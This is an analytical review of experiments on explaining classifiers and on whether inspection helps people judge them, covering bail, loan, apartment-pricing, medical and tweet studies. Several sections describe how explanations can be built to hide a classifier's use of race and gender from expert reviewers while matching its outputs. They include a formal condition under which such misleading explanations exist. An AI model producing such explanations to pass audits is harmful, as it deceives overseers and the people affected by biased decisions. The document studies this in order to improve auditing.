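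*DEXTER* (2025) describes a system that writes reports on image classifiers. It tested the system on two classifiers, one trained to have a gender bias and one without, and asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. Including an unbiased classifier improves on the husky experiment, because a system that reported bias every time would score badly. However, the raters assessed only the reports and did not have to decide what to do with the classifiers.

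Software of this kind tells auditors which feature to examine, so they don't have to guess. *XAudit* found explanations most useful when the auditor has a named feature to check. But only someone with domain expertise can settle whether a signal is spurious, as Adebayo and colleagues point out. For example, a program would flag "george" even in George Forman's own spam filter, where the word is a good clue.

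## The view that inspection persuades people to accept bad classifiers

Someone who searches an explanation for a bad feature and finds none will probably trust the classifier more. That is reasonable if the explanation would have listed the feature. But if the classifier uses the feature and the explanation omits it, inspection has made the person more willing to deploy a bad classifier. Some critics also doubt that people read explanations critically at all. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experimental evidence that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content, so its presence alone can increase trust. These critics expect inspection to raise acceptance of flawed classifiers at least as much as acceptance of sound ones.

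### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built explanations to mislead people who knew the subject. They used court records from 1990 to 2009 on about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. Each record has 37 features and is labeled "risky" if the defendant fled or committed a new crime and "not risky" otherwise.

The researchers first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which features a classifier should and should not use. The students were clearest that it should not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court.

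The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two desired features. It was a short set of nested if-then rules, one of which labelled any African American man who did not pay rent as risky. It was 83.3% accurate on held-out cases.

They adapted a method called MUSE to explain the classifier. MUSE summarises a classifier as another short set of if-then rules, chosen to be easy to read and to give the same answers as the classifier. The adapted version could also ban chosen features from the rules and favour rules that included others. Each of the three explanations it produced gave the same answer as the classifier in 97% to 99% of held-back cases.

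Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the classifier's real rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and answered the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" The instructions included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The other six students could explore the classifier by asking MUSE for different explanations.

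| What the students saw | Which of the four features it named | Match with the classifier's outputs | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | All four | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | None | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | Prior jail terms and failures to appear | 98.2% | 88% |
| Answers to their own queries (6 students) | Depended on the query | Varied | 16.7% |

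All five groups were judging the same classifier. In their written reasons, students mostly cited the presence or absence of race and gender.

### What the bail experiment can establish

Lakkaraju and Bastani do not report the group sizes, but the percentages suggest about ten students in each, since 9.1% fits one student in eleven and 88% fits eight in nine. If so, chance would produce a gap this large between those two groups less than once in a thousand tries. The evidence that an explanation without race and gender misled people is therefore strong despite the small sample. The difference between 70% and 88% depends on one or two students, so it is weak evidence that naming the desired features increased trust further.

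The result for free querying is less certain, because one acceptance in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. One in six is still clearly lower than eight in nine, but we can't tell from it whether free querying works as well as reading the real rules.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about depth of inspection than it may seem, because the three explanations were equally deep. Each summarised the whole classifier as a set of rules, yet acceptance ranged from 10% to 88% depending on which features the rules included. No group saw only the accuracy figure, so the experiment doesn't show how many students would have accepted the classifier without inspecting it. If 90% would have, even the most misleading explanation didn't increase acceptance.

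The students also never judged a sound classifier, so a student who rejected every classifier that mentioned race would have produced the same results as one who judged each classifier carefully. The experiment does imply that if a second classifier had really used the rules in the explanation that 88% of students accepted, students shown those rules could not have told the two classifiers apart.

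### Why matching outputs is not faithfulness

An explanation can match a classifier's outputs without using the same features, because other features may carry the same information. Suppose a classifier labels defendants by race alone, in a city where zip code predicts race correctly for 98 defendants in 100. An explanation that mentions only zip code will match 98% of the classifier's outputs. Changing only the race on a defendant's record will change the classifier's answer, but the explanation implies that it won't. Testing the explanation on held-back cases doesn't reveal this, because race and zip code go together in those cases too. The spam filter's reliance on "george" didn't show up in its test accuracy for the same reason.

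Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a perfect match can mislead. In their example, two features are always equal, the classifier uses the prohibited one and the explanation uses the desired one. They also give a condition under which a misleading explanation must exist:

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

- L(E, B) is the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier.
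- ε_R is the share in which the best substitute classifier, built without the prohibited features, disagrees with the original.
- ε_A is the extra disagreement that comes from explaining this substitute without the prohibited features.
- ε₊ is the most disagreement the reader will tolerate.

If the first three quantities are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the left side is 3.5%, so a reader who tolerates 5% disagreement can be misled. The condition is easiest to meet when the data contain good stand-ins for the prohibited features. Banning race from an explanation then reduces its accuracy only slightly, so a high match rate is not evidence that the classifier ignores race.

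A better way to test an explanation's faithfulness is to change the input and check whether the classifier responds as the explanation implies. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps this way. Their classifiers sorted maps of the working and faulty chips on silicon wafers into nine classes, such as a ring of defects at the edge. They blanked out pixels from the most to the least highlighted in each heatmap and recorded the probability the classifier still assigned to its original answer. The deletion score is the average of these probabilities, and a low score means that the heatmap ranked the important pixels first.

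| Classifier and heatmap method | Deletion score | Score with pixels removed in random order |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet121 with Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM helped people more than the other methods in the husky test by Colin and colleagues, but here it did no better than random order on two networks whose accuracy averaged about 90% across the nine classes. RISE, a slower method that tries thousands of random masks, scored 0.091 and 0.130 on the same networks, which shows that they did depend on particular pixels. For ResNet18, Grad-CAM highlighted almost the same upper-left patch on every wafer. When the highlights were laid over the wafer maps, they still appeared to vary with the defect, largely because the wafer's own pattern showed through.

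Faithfulness scores also depend on the test. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of blanking them, ViT-Tiny's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 (lower is better), and ResNet18 had the best score, at 0.559. On photographs of manufactured products, ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped most with the real defects but had the worst deletion score of the four networks' standard heatmaps. An engineer who trusted heatmaps that highlighted the defect would have been most reassured by the ones least faithful to the classifier's decisions. The audit shows that plausible heatmaps can be unfaithful, but it had no human participants, so it can't show how often such heatmaps persuade people.

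### Charts that reveal or obscure bias

Explanations can change how people judge a classifier even when nobody has falsified them. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, most with little knowledge of machine learning, about a classifier that recommended loans. It used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and in a test set it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw seven recommendations with explanation charts, including different recommendations for a man and a woman who differed only in sex.

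Across six common types of chart, people who understood the classifier better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). In a statistical analysis, perceived bias explained this link, since people who understood the classifier better saw more bias in it, and those who saw more bias trusted it less. Charts based on LIME produced the best understanding, but trust was highest with charts that plot how the prediction would change with each feature and leave the reader to work out which features matter most.

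The researchers followed this with three controlled experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to a chart of the biased classifier | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased classifier with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Explaining the biased classifier with a more complicated chart instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

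The results for the fairer classifier favour inspection, because people who saw a clear chart trusted that classifier more than the biased one. The bail study could not measure whether people made this distinction. However, no group saw the recommendations without a chart, and the recommendations alone may have revealed some of the bias.

The comparison of charts supports the critics. Showing people the more complicated chart raised their trust almost half as much as making the classifier fairer did, although both charts described the same classifier and people understood it about equally well with either one. A vendor who wanted approval could choose that chart without saying anything false.

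Participants only gave ratings and did not have to decide whether to deploy the classifier. Self-interest and agreement with the classifier's decision seem to have mattered more than chart design. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants expected the classifier to give them a loan, or expected it to refuse them and thought the refusal correct, though this comparison was not experimental.

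### Explanations written by language models

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding fluent text written by a language model to explanation charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.47 standard deviations and of their trust by 0.39. These ratings do not show whether the extra trust was justified.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations of an AI system's answers made students more confident but not more accurate. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a grid. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap or text from a language model. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence in their own answers, on a five-point scale, went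 from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8% and their confidence rose to 3.81.

In an earlier abstract of this work, Cohen, Feng and Bloch called the pattern a "Persuasion Paradox". They wrote that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance, and that in visual puzzles the explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. They make weaker claims in the latest version. In a second experiment, with 100 students, those who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probabilities for each option. With only 20 students in each group, the differences between the types of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and no type of support improved accuracy significantly beyond the AI's answer alone.

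In a third experiment, by contrast, explanations improved people's accuracy. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also corrected more of the AI's errors (47.5% against 27.5%). Cohen and colleagues suggest that format may partly explain why the results differed. A written explanation can make the structure of an LSAT argument explicit, but readers have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle into spatial terms. The experiments also used different AI models, so they can't isolate the cause. The benefit may not extend to explanations of classifiers, because a fluent account of why a lesion looks malignant need not reflect what the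 classifier based its decision on.

One-sided explanations seem particularly risky. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. Explanations led participants to accept more of an AI's answers. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only the case for an answer, and lowest when participants saw the case for and against. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Danry and colleagues found in 2025 that adversarial explanations, which are deliberately deceptive, can persuade people more than accurate explanations or none.

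### Whether the fault lies in the explanations

Supporters of inspection can reply that these results count against misleading or shallow explanations, not against inspection itself. In the bail study, about nine in ten of the students who read the real rules rejected the classifier, and so did five of the six who could query it freely. Showing explicit numbers also lowered trust in the biased loan classifier. If supporters are right, the remedy is closer inspection or better explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest interactive explanations and explanations based on causes rather than correlations.

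The reply accounts well for the bail results, but its remedy is often unavailable. The students could read the real rules only because the researchers had built the classifier as a short list of rules. A large neural network has no such list, so inspectors must rely on explanations whose faithfulness is hard to establish. The six students who queried the classifier also had an advantage, because they had already taken part in the survey about which features to prohibit. MUSE can answer questions such as how the classifier treats defendants of different races, but an inspector who does not think to ask about race gets less from it.

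A larger study gives less encouraging evidence about free querying. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some used a dashboard of five explanation methods, and others asked for the same explanations through a chat interface. They could find out which features mattered most, or change an applicant's details and see the new prediction. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and a chat interface run by a language model made this worse. He et al. suggest that exploring explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which they thought they understood the system better than they did. The participants were judging applicants, not deciding whether to deploy the classifier, so the result does not contradict the finding from the six law students.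 But it shows that freedom to query is not enough to prevent overtrust.

Accurate explanations can also lead people to accept biased predictions. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and another used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The explanations came directly from the weights of a simple model, so they correctly showed how it used each displayed feature.

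People were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the explanation named gender, but not when it named a university. In both cases, people who saw explanations predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than people who saw only the model's predictions, and their predictions for men did not change significantly. Even those who noticed the bias tended to go along with it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the predictions instead of challenging them.

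The researchers then told participants that the model was biased. In the university version, they also told some participants which universities were associated with women. Receiving both pieces of information made people who saw no explanations more aware of the unfairness, but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. When people in the university version also saw explanations, the information improved both their awareness and their decisions. The explanations had increased agreement with the bias before people were told about it, but helped them correct it afterwards.

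## The view that too much detail weakens judgement

Some researchers worry about the amount of detail in an explanation as well as its truth, because even an accurate explanation can do harm if it draws attention away from the case a person is judging. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) states more generally that the same information can improve or impair a decision, depending on the context. On this view, people who look deeper into a model become worse at noticing its mistakes once they have more to read than they can use.

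The best evidence comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, who ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Their model predicts apartment prices, so it is not a classifier, but it works much like a linear one. It reports a weighted total, which a linear classifier would compare with a threshold. Participants also had to notice when the model had misjudged an unusual case, as users of classifiers must. However, people can adjust a predicted price by any amount, whereas they can only accept or overrule a category. The researchers note that classification tasks might give different results.

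### One model shown in four ways

The model priced apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a short formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet therefore comes to $1,015,000. A second version kept these weights and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices. When rounded to the nearest $100,000, their predictions were the same for all but one apartment in the experiment.

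The researchers randomly assigned people to a two-feature or an eight-feature version of the model, with its weights shown or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The model's predictions were the same in all four groups, so any difference in behaviour between them came from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group had no model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, workers who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, rated how confident they were that the prediction was right, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model prices it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. This price is too high because the model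 does not account for the number of bathrooms per bedroom.

### What visible weights changed

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing their model's predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden followed theirs. On average, people would have done better if they had adopted the model's price unchanged.

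People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not. That apartment was invented, so its true price is unknown, but people without any model gave lower estimates. The eleventh apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, so its sale price was known. People who saw the weights made larger errors on it, although their estimates were not significantly closer to or farther from the model's prediction than those of the other groups.

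People with the visible two-feature model also rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature model, but their behaviour did not reflect this extra confidence. In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to resemble typical American ones. The difference in confidence was no longer significant, but people who saw the weights still corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less. The evidence that visible weights hinder correction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raise confidence.

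### Weight of advice

The distance between a person's final estimate and the model's prediction does not show whether the model changed the person's mind. In the third experiment, 1,000 people therefore estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people use advice:

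weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| ÷ |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is their final estimate, and m is the model's prediction. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they averaged it with their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted it.

If the model predicts $1,200,000, a person who starts at $700,000 and ends at $1,100,000 has a weight of 0.8, while a person who starts at $1,100,000 and stays there has a weight of 0. Both finish $100,000 from the prediction, but only the first changed their estimate in response to it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction. It also ignores direction, so a person who starts at $800,000 and moves down to $600,000 scores 0.5, the same as a person who moves up to $1,000,000. For a classifier, the formula works if people state probabilities. If they only choose a category, researchers can count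 how often they switch, as they do when measuring relative AI reliance.

Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Attributing the hidden model's predictions to a "human expert" instead of a model also made no significant difference. People who saw the weights corrected the predictions for unusual apartments about as well as everyone else, unlike in the first two experiments.

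### The evidence for information overload

Information overload occurs when people receive more information than they can process and so miss something important. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. If so, the penalty would have disappeared in the third experiment because people had to look at each apartment and price it before they saw any weights.

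However, the third experiment allowed another explanation. In the first two, people guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the weights could guess the model's inflated prediction quite accurately, and that high number may have raised their own estimate, an effect known as anchoring. In the third experiment, they saw their own first estimate instead.

The researchers designed the fourth experiment to distinguish these explanations. They used only the two-feature version and no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction. Half of the 800 participants saw a red message beside two unusual apartments, which pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who didn't. With the message, the difference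 between the two groups was essentially zero for the apartment from the earlier experiments, and not statistically significant for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Nobody guessed the model's prediction in this experiment, so anchoring on such a guess can't explain the penalty here.

A lapse of attention fits the results better than persuasion does. People who can see that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom may find its price more convincing. But if the weights had made the model more persuasive in general, people should also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, and they did not.

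"Overload" is still a strong word for the effect of two weights and a constant, and the experiments did not measure attention directly. The registered hypotheses compared visible with hidden weights once with the message and once without it, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the message shrank the penalty. An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments gives the overload explanation some further support. On ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. Their own price estimates also differed most from those predictions and had the largest errors.

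The researchers read the same weights and found the model's weakness, which was that it added a lot to the predicted price for each bathroom, whatever the rest of the apartment was like. They chose the unusual apartments to exploit this. So weights that hindered people pricing one apartment helped the researchers study the model as a whole. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model is in a position more like the researchers'. The participants never had to say whether anyone should use the model, so the experiments show that detail can impair everyday reliance on a model, but they don't show how it affects deployment decisions.

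Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own prediction before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's internals until users request them. None of these remedies requires withholding the weights from an auditor.

### Clinicians and a breast cancer classifier

An experiment with a real classifier found a similar drawback. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians to diagnose ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then with a classifier that was 81% accurate and gave more information at each stage. They judged ten images per stage.

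| What the classifier displayed | Clinicians' accuracy | Change in trust | Change in ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | (starting point) | (starting point) |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| The same, with the tumour's location | 66.3% | +0.06 | −0.11 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% | −0.15 | −0.46 |

Trust and ease of understanding are on five-point scales. The drops in accuracy at the two most detailed levels and in ease of understanding at the last level were statistically significant, but none of the changes in trust was. The clinicians' stated trust therefore gave little sign that they were less accurate with the more detailed displays. They still did better with any version of the classifier than without it.

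Every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or harder images towards the end could also have lowered accuracy. It is also unclear whether the clinicians were overloaded. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, analysed how demanding and stressful the clinicians found each stage. Stress rose significantly only when the display added the tumour's location, and mental demand did not rise significantly at any level. The added detail may have misled the clinicians without overloading them, for example if the highlighted location was wrong.

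### Whether a middle level of detail is best

Experiments that compare three or more levels of detail give little support to the idea that a moderate amount works best. The idea assumes that too little information leaves people ignorant and too much overwhelms them. In two of the experiments, people reported the most trust at the middle level, but the evidence on understanding and error detection does not show the same pattern.

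Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, expected to find a "sweet spot" between too little and too much detail. They built a music recommender with a classifier that predicted whether a listener would like a song, and gave 17 people explanations of it that varied in soundness and completeness. Soundness is how accurately each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. The classifier combined 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, while less sound ones substituted a single tree or a rule with one feature.

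People given the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding, while most people given explanations of medium soundness and completeness scored near the bottom. People given sound but incomplete explanations also understood the system poorly. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from people whose explanations covered the whole system but reduced the classifier to one feature. One participant could not see why the recommender kept giving loudness as its only reason.

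With four or five people in each group, these differences are only suggestive. The participants also had far more time than most users. They heard up to eight songs in a session of less than two hours, and a researcher asked them about each recommendation. The study measured how well they could describe the system, but in the apartment experiments, understanding did not help people catch errors. The study does show that a shorter explanation can be harder to accept if it leaves out too much.

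*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) found an advantage for a middle level of detail, but only among disappointed learners. In an online course, 103 learners submitted essays for peer grading, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or lenient graders. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read how the algorithm worked, and a third read this and saw their original grades too. Kizilcec combined their answers to four questions about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust into a score from 0 to 6.

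Among learners whose grade was clearly lower than they had expected, average trust was 3.02 when they saw only the grade, 3.72 when they also saw the explanation, and 2.77 when they saw the original grades as well. The amount of information made no clear difference to the other learners' trust. The drop in trust may not be due to the amount of information, because the original grades were also a different kind of information. Seeing them may have drawn learners' attention back to a result they disliked, or given them a specific adjustment to object to. The study did not test whether learners could tell accurate grades from inaccurate ones, so higher trust was not necessarily warranted.

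Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their model, which was not a classifier, translated questions into database queries, and 97 students without programming experience judged whether its answers were correct. One group saw only the model's confidence. Another also saw which words in the question had mattered most, and a third saw this information for each step of the query, with the steps explained in plain English.

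| Detail | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 50.5% | 18.3 points |
| Medium | 68.6% | 51.5% | 17.1 points |
| High | 72.8% | 54.7% | 18.0 points |

The most detailed explanations seem to have made students slightly more willing to accept any answer, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Students in every group judged about 60% of the answers correctly, only a little above the 57% they would have scored by accepting everything. The researchers favour the medium level of detail because that group improved with practice and its trust in the model fell least. But the model was wrong on 13 of the 30 questions, so a larger fall in trust may have been justified.

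In experiments on explanation length, longer explanations also slow people down more clearly than they reduce accuracy. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Narayanan and colleagues found in a 2018 study of 100 people that longer explanations made participants slower and less satisfied. Rai and colleagues add that accuracy in that study did not change significantly. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested explanations of an image classifier's decisions based on concepts visible in the picture. With more concepts, people took longer and recognised them less reliably, but the class that their answers pointed to matched the classifier's output about equally often with 8, 16 or 32 concepts (64.8%, 63.2% and 63.6%).

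People sometimes predict slightly better when they can see how a model works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people predicted demand for bicycles with help from a model. Their average error was 108.8 when they could see how the model worked and 115.9 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people who saw an explanation of a forecasting model forecast most accurately, while those who saw none rated their own understanding highest. People's ratings of their own understanding are therefore a poor guide to how much detail they need.

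Two experiments from 2026 suggest that an explanation's content and its reader's knowledge matter as well as its length. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that adding explanations to a bare prediction made people rely on the prediction more, largely when it was wrong, though overall accuracy did not change meaningfully. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a short summary of an AI's reasoning worked well for people who already knew how to solve the problem but was the most harmful of the explanations tested for people who did not.

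### Depth against breadth under a fixed budget

Apart from any effect on attention, more detail means fewer cases, because an auditor spends longer on each one. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DEPTHBENCHCAD*, measured this trade-off for AI systems that write programs for computer-aided design (CAD). They studied how reliable audits of the generated programs are, not classifiers or human trust, but their statistical argument applies to any audit that checks several things about each of several cases.

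A CAD program may draw a part correctly and then fail when an engineer changes the thickness or moves a hole. Yang and colleagues prepared 16 such edits for each design task and wanted to know how often a system's programs fail across tasks and edits. If an auditor samples q tasks, has the system write g programs for each and checks k of the M available edits, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

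σ_T²/q + σ_G²/(qg) + (1/k − 1/M) × σ_E²/(qg).

The three σ² terms measure how much failure rates vary between tasks and between programs for the same task, and how much results vary between edits to the same program. Checking more edits per program reduces only the last part of the formula and leaves less of the budget for new tasks and programs, which are the only way to reduce the other two parts.

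The researchers compared checking 4 edits per program with checking all 16, on a budget equivalent to 1,024 edit checks. For one system, which used little of the budget to write each program, checking all 16 reduced coverage from 184 programs to 48. This established exactly how each of those 48 programs behaved, but the mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 69%. For another system, generating each program used as much of the budget as 16 edit checks, so checking all 16 edits reduced coverage only from 46 tasks to 30. Results also varied a lot between edits to the same program, and the error fell by 58%.

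In an invented example of the same trade-off, an auditor has 1,050 minutes to estimate how often an irrelevant change to a case alters a classifier's verdict. Testing each altered copy takes one minute. An email takes one minute to prepare, and most of the variation is between emails, since the verdict on some changes with almost any alteration and the verdict on others never does. A medical scan takes 20 minutes to prepare, and most of the variation is between alterations of the same scan. The typical error below is the standard deviation of the estimate, assuming variances of 0.20 for the larger source of variation and 0.04 for the smaller.

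| Audit | One altered copy per case | Five altered copies per case |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 525 cases, typical error 2.1 points | 175 cases, typical error 3.4 points |
| Medical scans | 50 cases, typical error 6.9 points | 42 cases, typical error 4.4 points |

The auditor should therefore test more emails with one alteration each, but examine each scan more thoroughly. An auditor seldom knows beforehand which situation applies. Yang and colleagues used separate pilot data to predict whether deeper checks would help, and were right in 19 of 20 comparisons, but a full pilot took between two and almost six times as much work as the audit itself. In their main set of tasks, always checking all 16 edits gave a lower average error across the five systems than the strategies that used pilot data to choose the depth, so their results don't favour shallow checks in general.

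They also found that auditors can easily overstate what their checks have established. Programs written for the same task share its difficulties, so they do not provide fully independent evidence. When the researchers ignored this, intervals that should have contained the true failure rate 95% of the time did so only 92% of the time on average, and 87% for one system. Someone who tests a classifier on many variations of a few similar cases risks the same mistake.

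The formula applies to average failure rates, but an auditor looking for a disqualifying rule, such as the use of race in the bail classifier, needs only one confirmed instance to reject the classifier.

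## The view that watching a classifier perform matters more than inspecting it

An auditor who checks a classifier on many cases learns how often it fails, even without learning why. Some researchers think ordinary users form their trust in much the same way, by watching what the classifier gets right and wrong, and that explanations and other background information affect their trust far less. If so, trust should rise and fall with performance in experiments that vary performance and explanations separately, and a good explanation should not restore trust in a classifier that people have seen fail.

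### Fifteen skin lesions and five introductions

The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues compared what people are told about a classifier with what they see it do. The researchers recruited 418 adults in the UK, a sample meant to match the population in sex, age and region. Each person judged 15 predictions from a classifier that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Every prediction came with the photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the case resembled the training data, and a heatmap.

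Before the task, each person received one of five introductions.

| Introduction | Example predictions |
|---|---|
| Little information | None |
| Positive examples | Two that the classifier was confident about |
| Negative examples | Two that it was not confident about |
| Full disclosure | One of each |
| Limitations | One of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the output a lot |

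The researchers also prepared five sets of 15 cases and gave each person one set. The classifier was right more often in some sets than in others, but every set included at least one melanoma it missed and one harmless mole it called a melanoma.

After each case, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The two trust ratings had a correlation of 0.93, so the researchers combined them. They calculated calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the classifier's measured performance. They repeated the calculation with six benchmarks, including the classifier's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the cases the person saw, and its recall, which is the share of melanomas it caught.

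Averaged over the benchmarks, the set of cases people saw explained 30.6% of the variance in calibration (how far off they were) for the trust ratings and 33.1% for the accuracy estimates. The introduction explained only about 3% more. Whether the examples were positive or negative made no difference. Compared with giving little information, disclosing the limitations changed the calibration of trust on only three of the six benchmarks and the calibration of accuracy estimates on four.

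### Why the skin-lesion study supports the view only in part

Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were. But the set of cases would affect calibration even if nobody had noticed, because it also determines the accuracy that trust is compared with. Suppose everyone gives every prediction a trust rating of 70. People whose classifier was right on 70% of their cases are then perfectly calibrated, and people whose classifier was right on 50% are 20 points off. Here the set of cases explains all of the variance in calibration, although no one's trust responded to performance.

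The trust ratings avoid this problem, and they suggest instead that what people had been told mattered almost as much as what they saw. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variance in people's trust ratings and 6.8% of the variance in their accuracy estimates. The introduction explained a further 5.4% and 5.0%.

It is also doubtful that the participants watched the classifier perform. They never learned which lesions were melanomas, so they had to use the photograph, the scores, the heatmap and a short lesson on spotting skin cancer to guess whether each prediction was right. A set of cases could have raised trust because its reliability scores were high. Since everyone saw the same display, the experiment also did not test whether removing the heatmaps would have changed their trust.

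The researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants never found out when they were wrong. This negative result is weak, because the researchers could not reliably fit their statistical model of calibration over time. They could track only trust, which fell by about 0.2 points per case on the 100-point scale.

Surprisingly, disclosing the limitations seems to have increased trust. People who had seen that a small change to a photograph could alter the output gave the predictions an average trust rating of 73, compared with 67 for people who had seen no examples. Perhaps the disclosure seemed candid or taught people to read the display.

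### Good classifiers with nonsensical explanations

*Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019) reports an experiment in which people could see a classifier's mistakes for themselves. The 327 participants acted as a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each saw 15 tweets with verdicts from one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Papenmeier produced the worst one by training it on reversed labels. Some participants saw only the tweets and verdicts, while others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either words that had influenced the verdict or words picked at random.

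Papenmeier checked that the two kinds of explanation differed. The best classifier reproduced its original classification 97% of the time when given only the four influential words of each tweet, and 74% of the time when given four random words.

Accuracy affected people's reported trust more than explanations did. Adding explanations did not generally increase trust, and truthful explanations did not persuade people to trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. The quality of the explanation mattered only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, which people trusted less when the highlighted words were random. People therefore seem to use explanations mainly when they are unsure from a classifier's performance whether to trust it.

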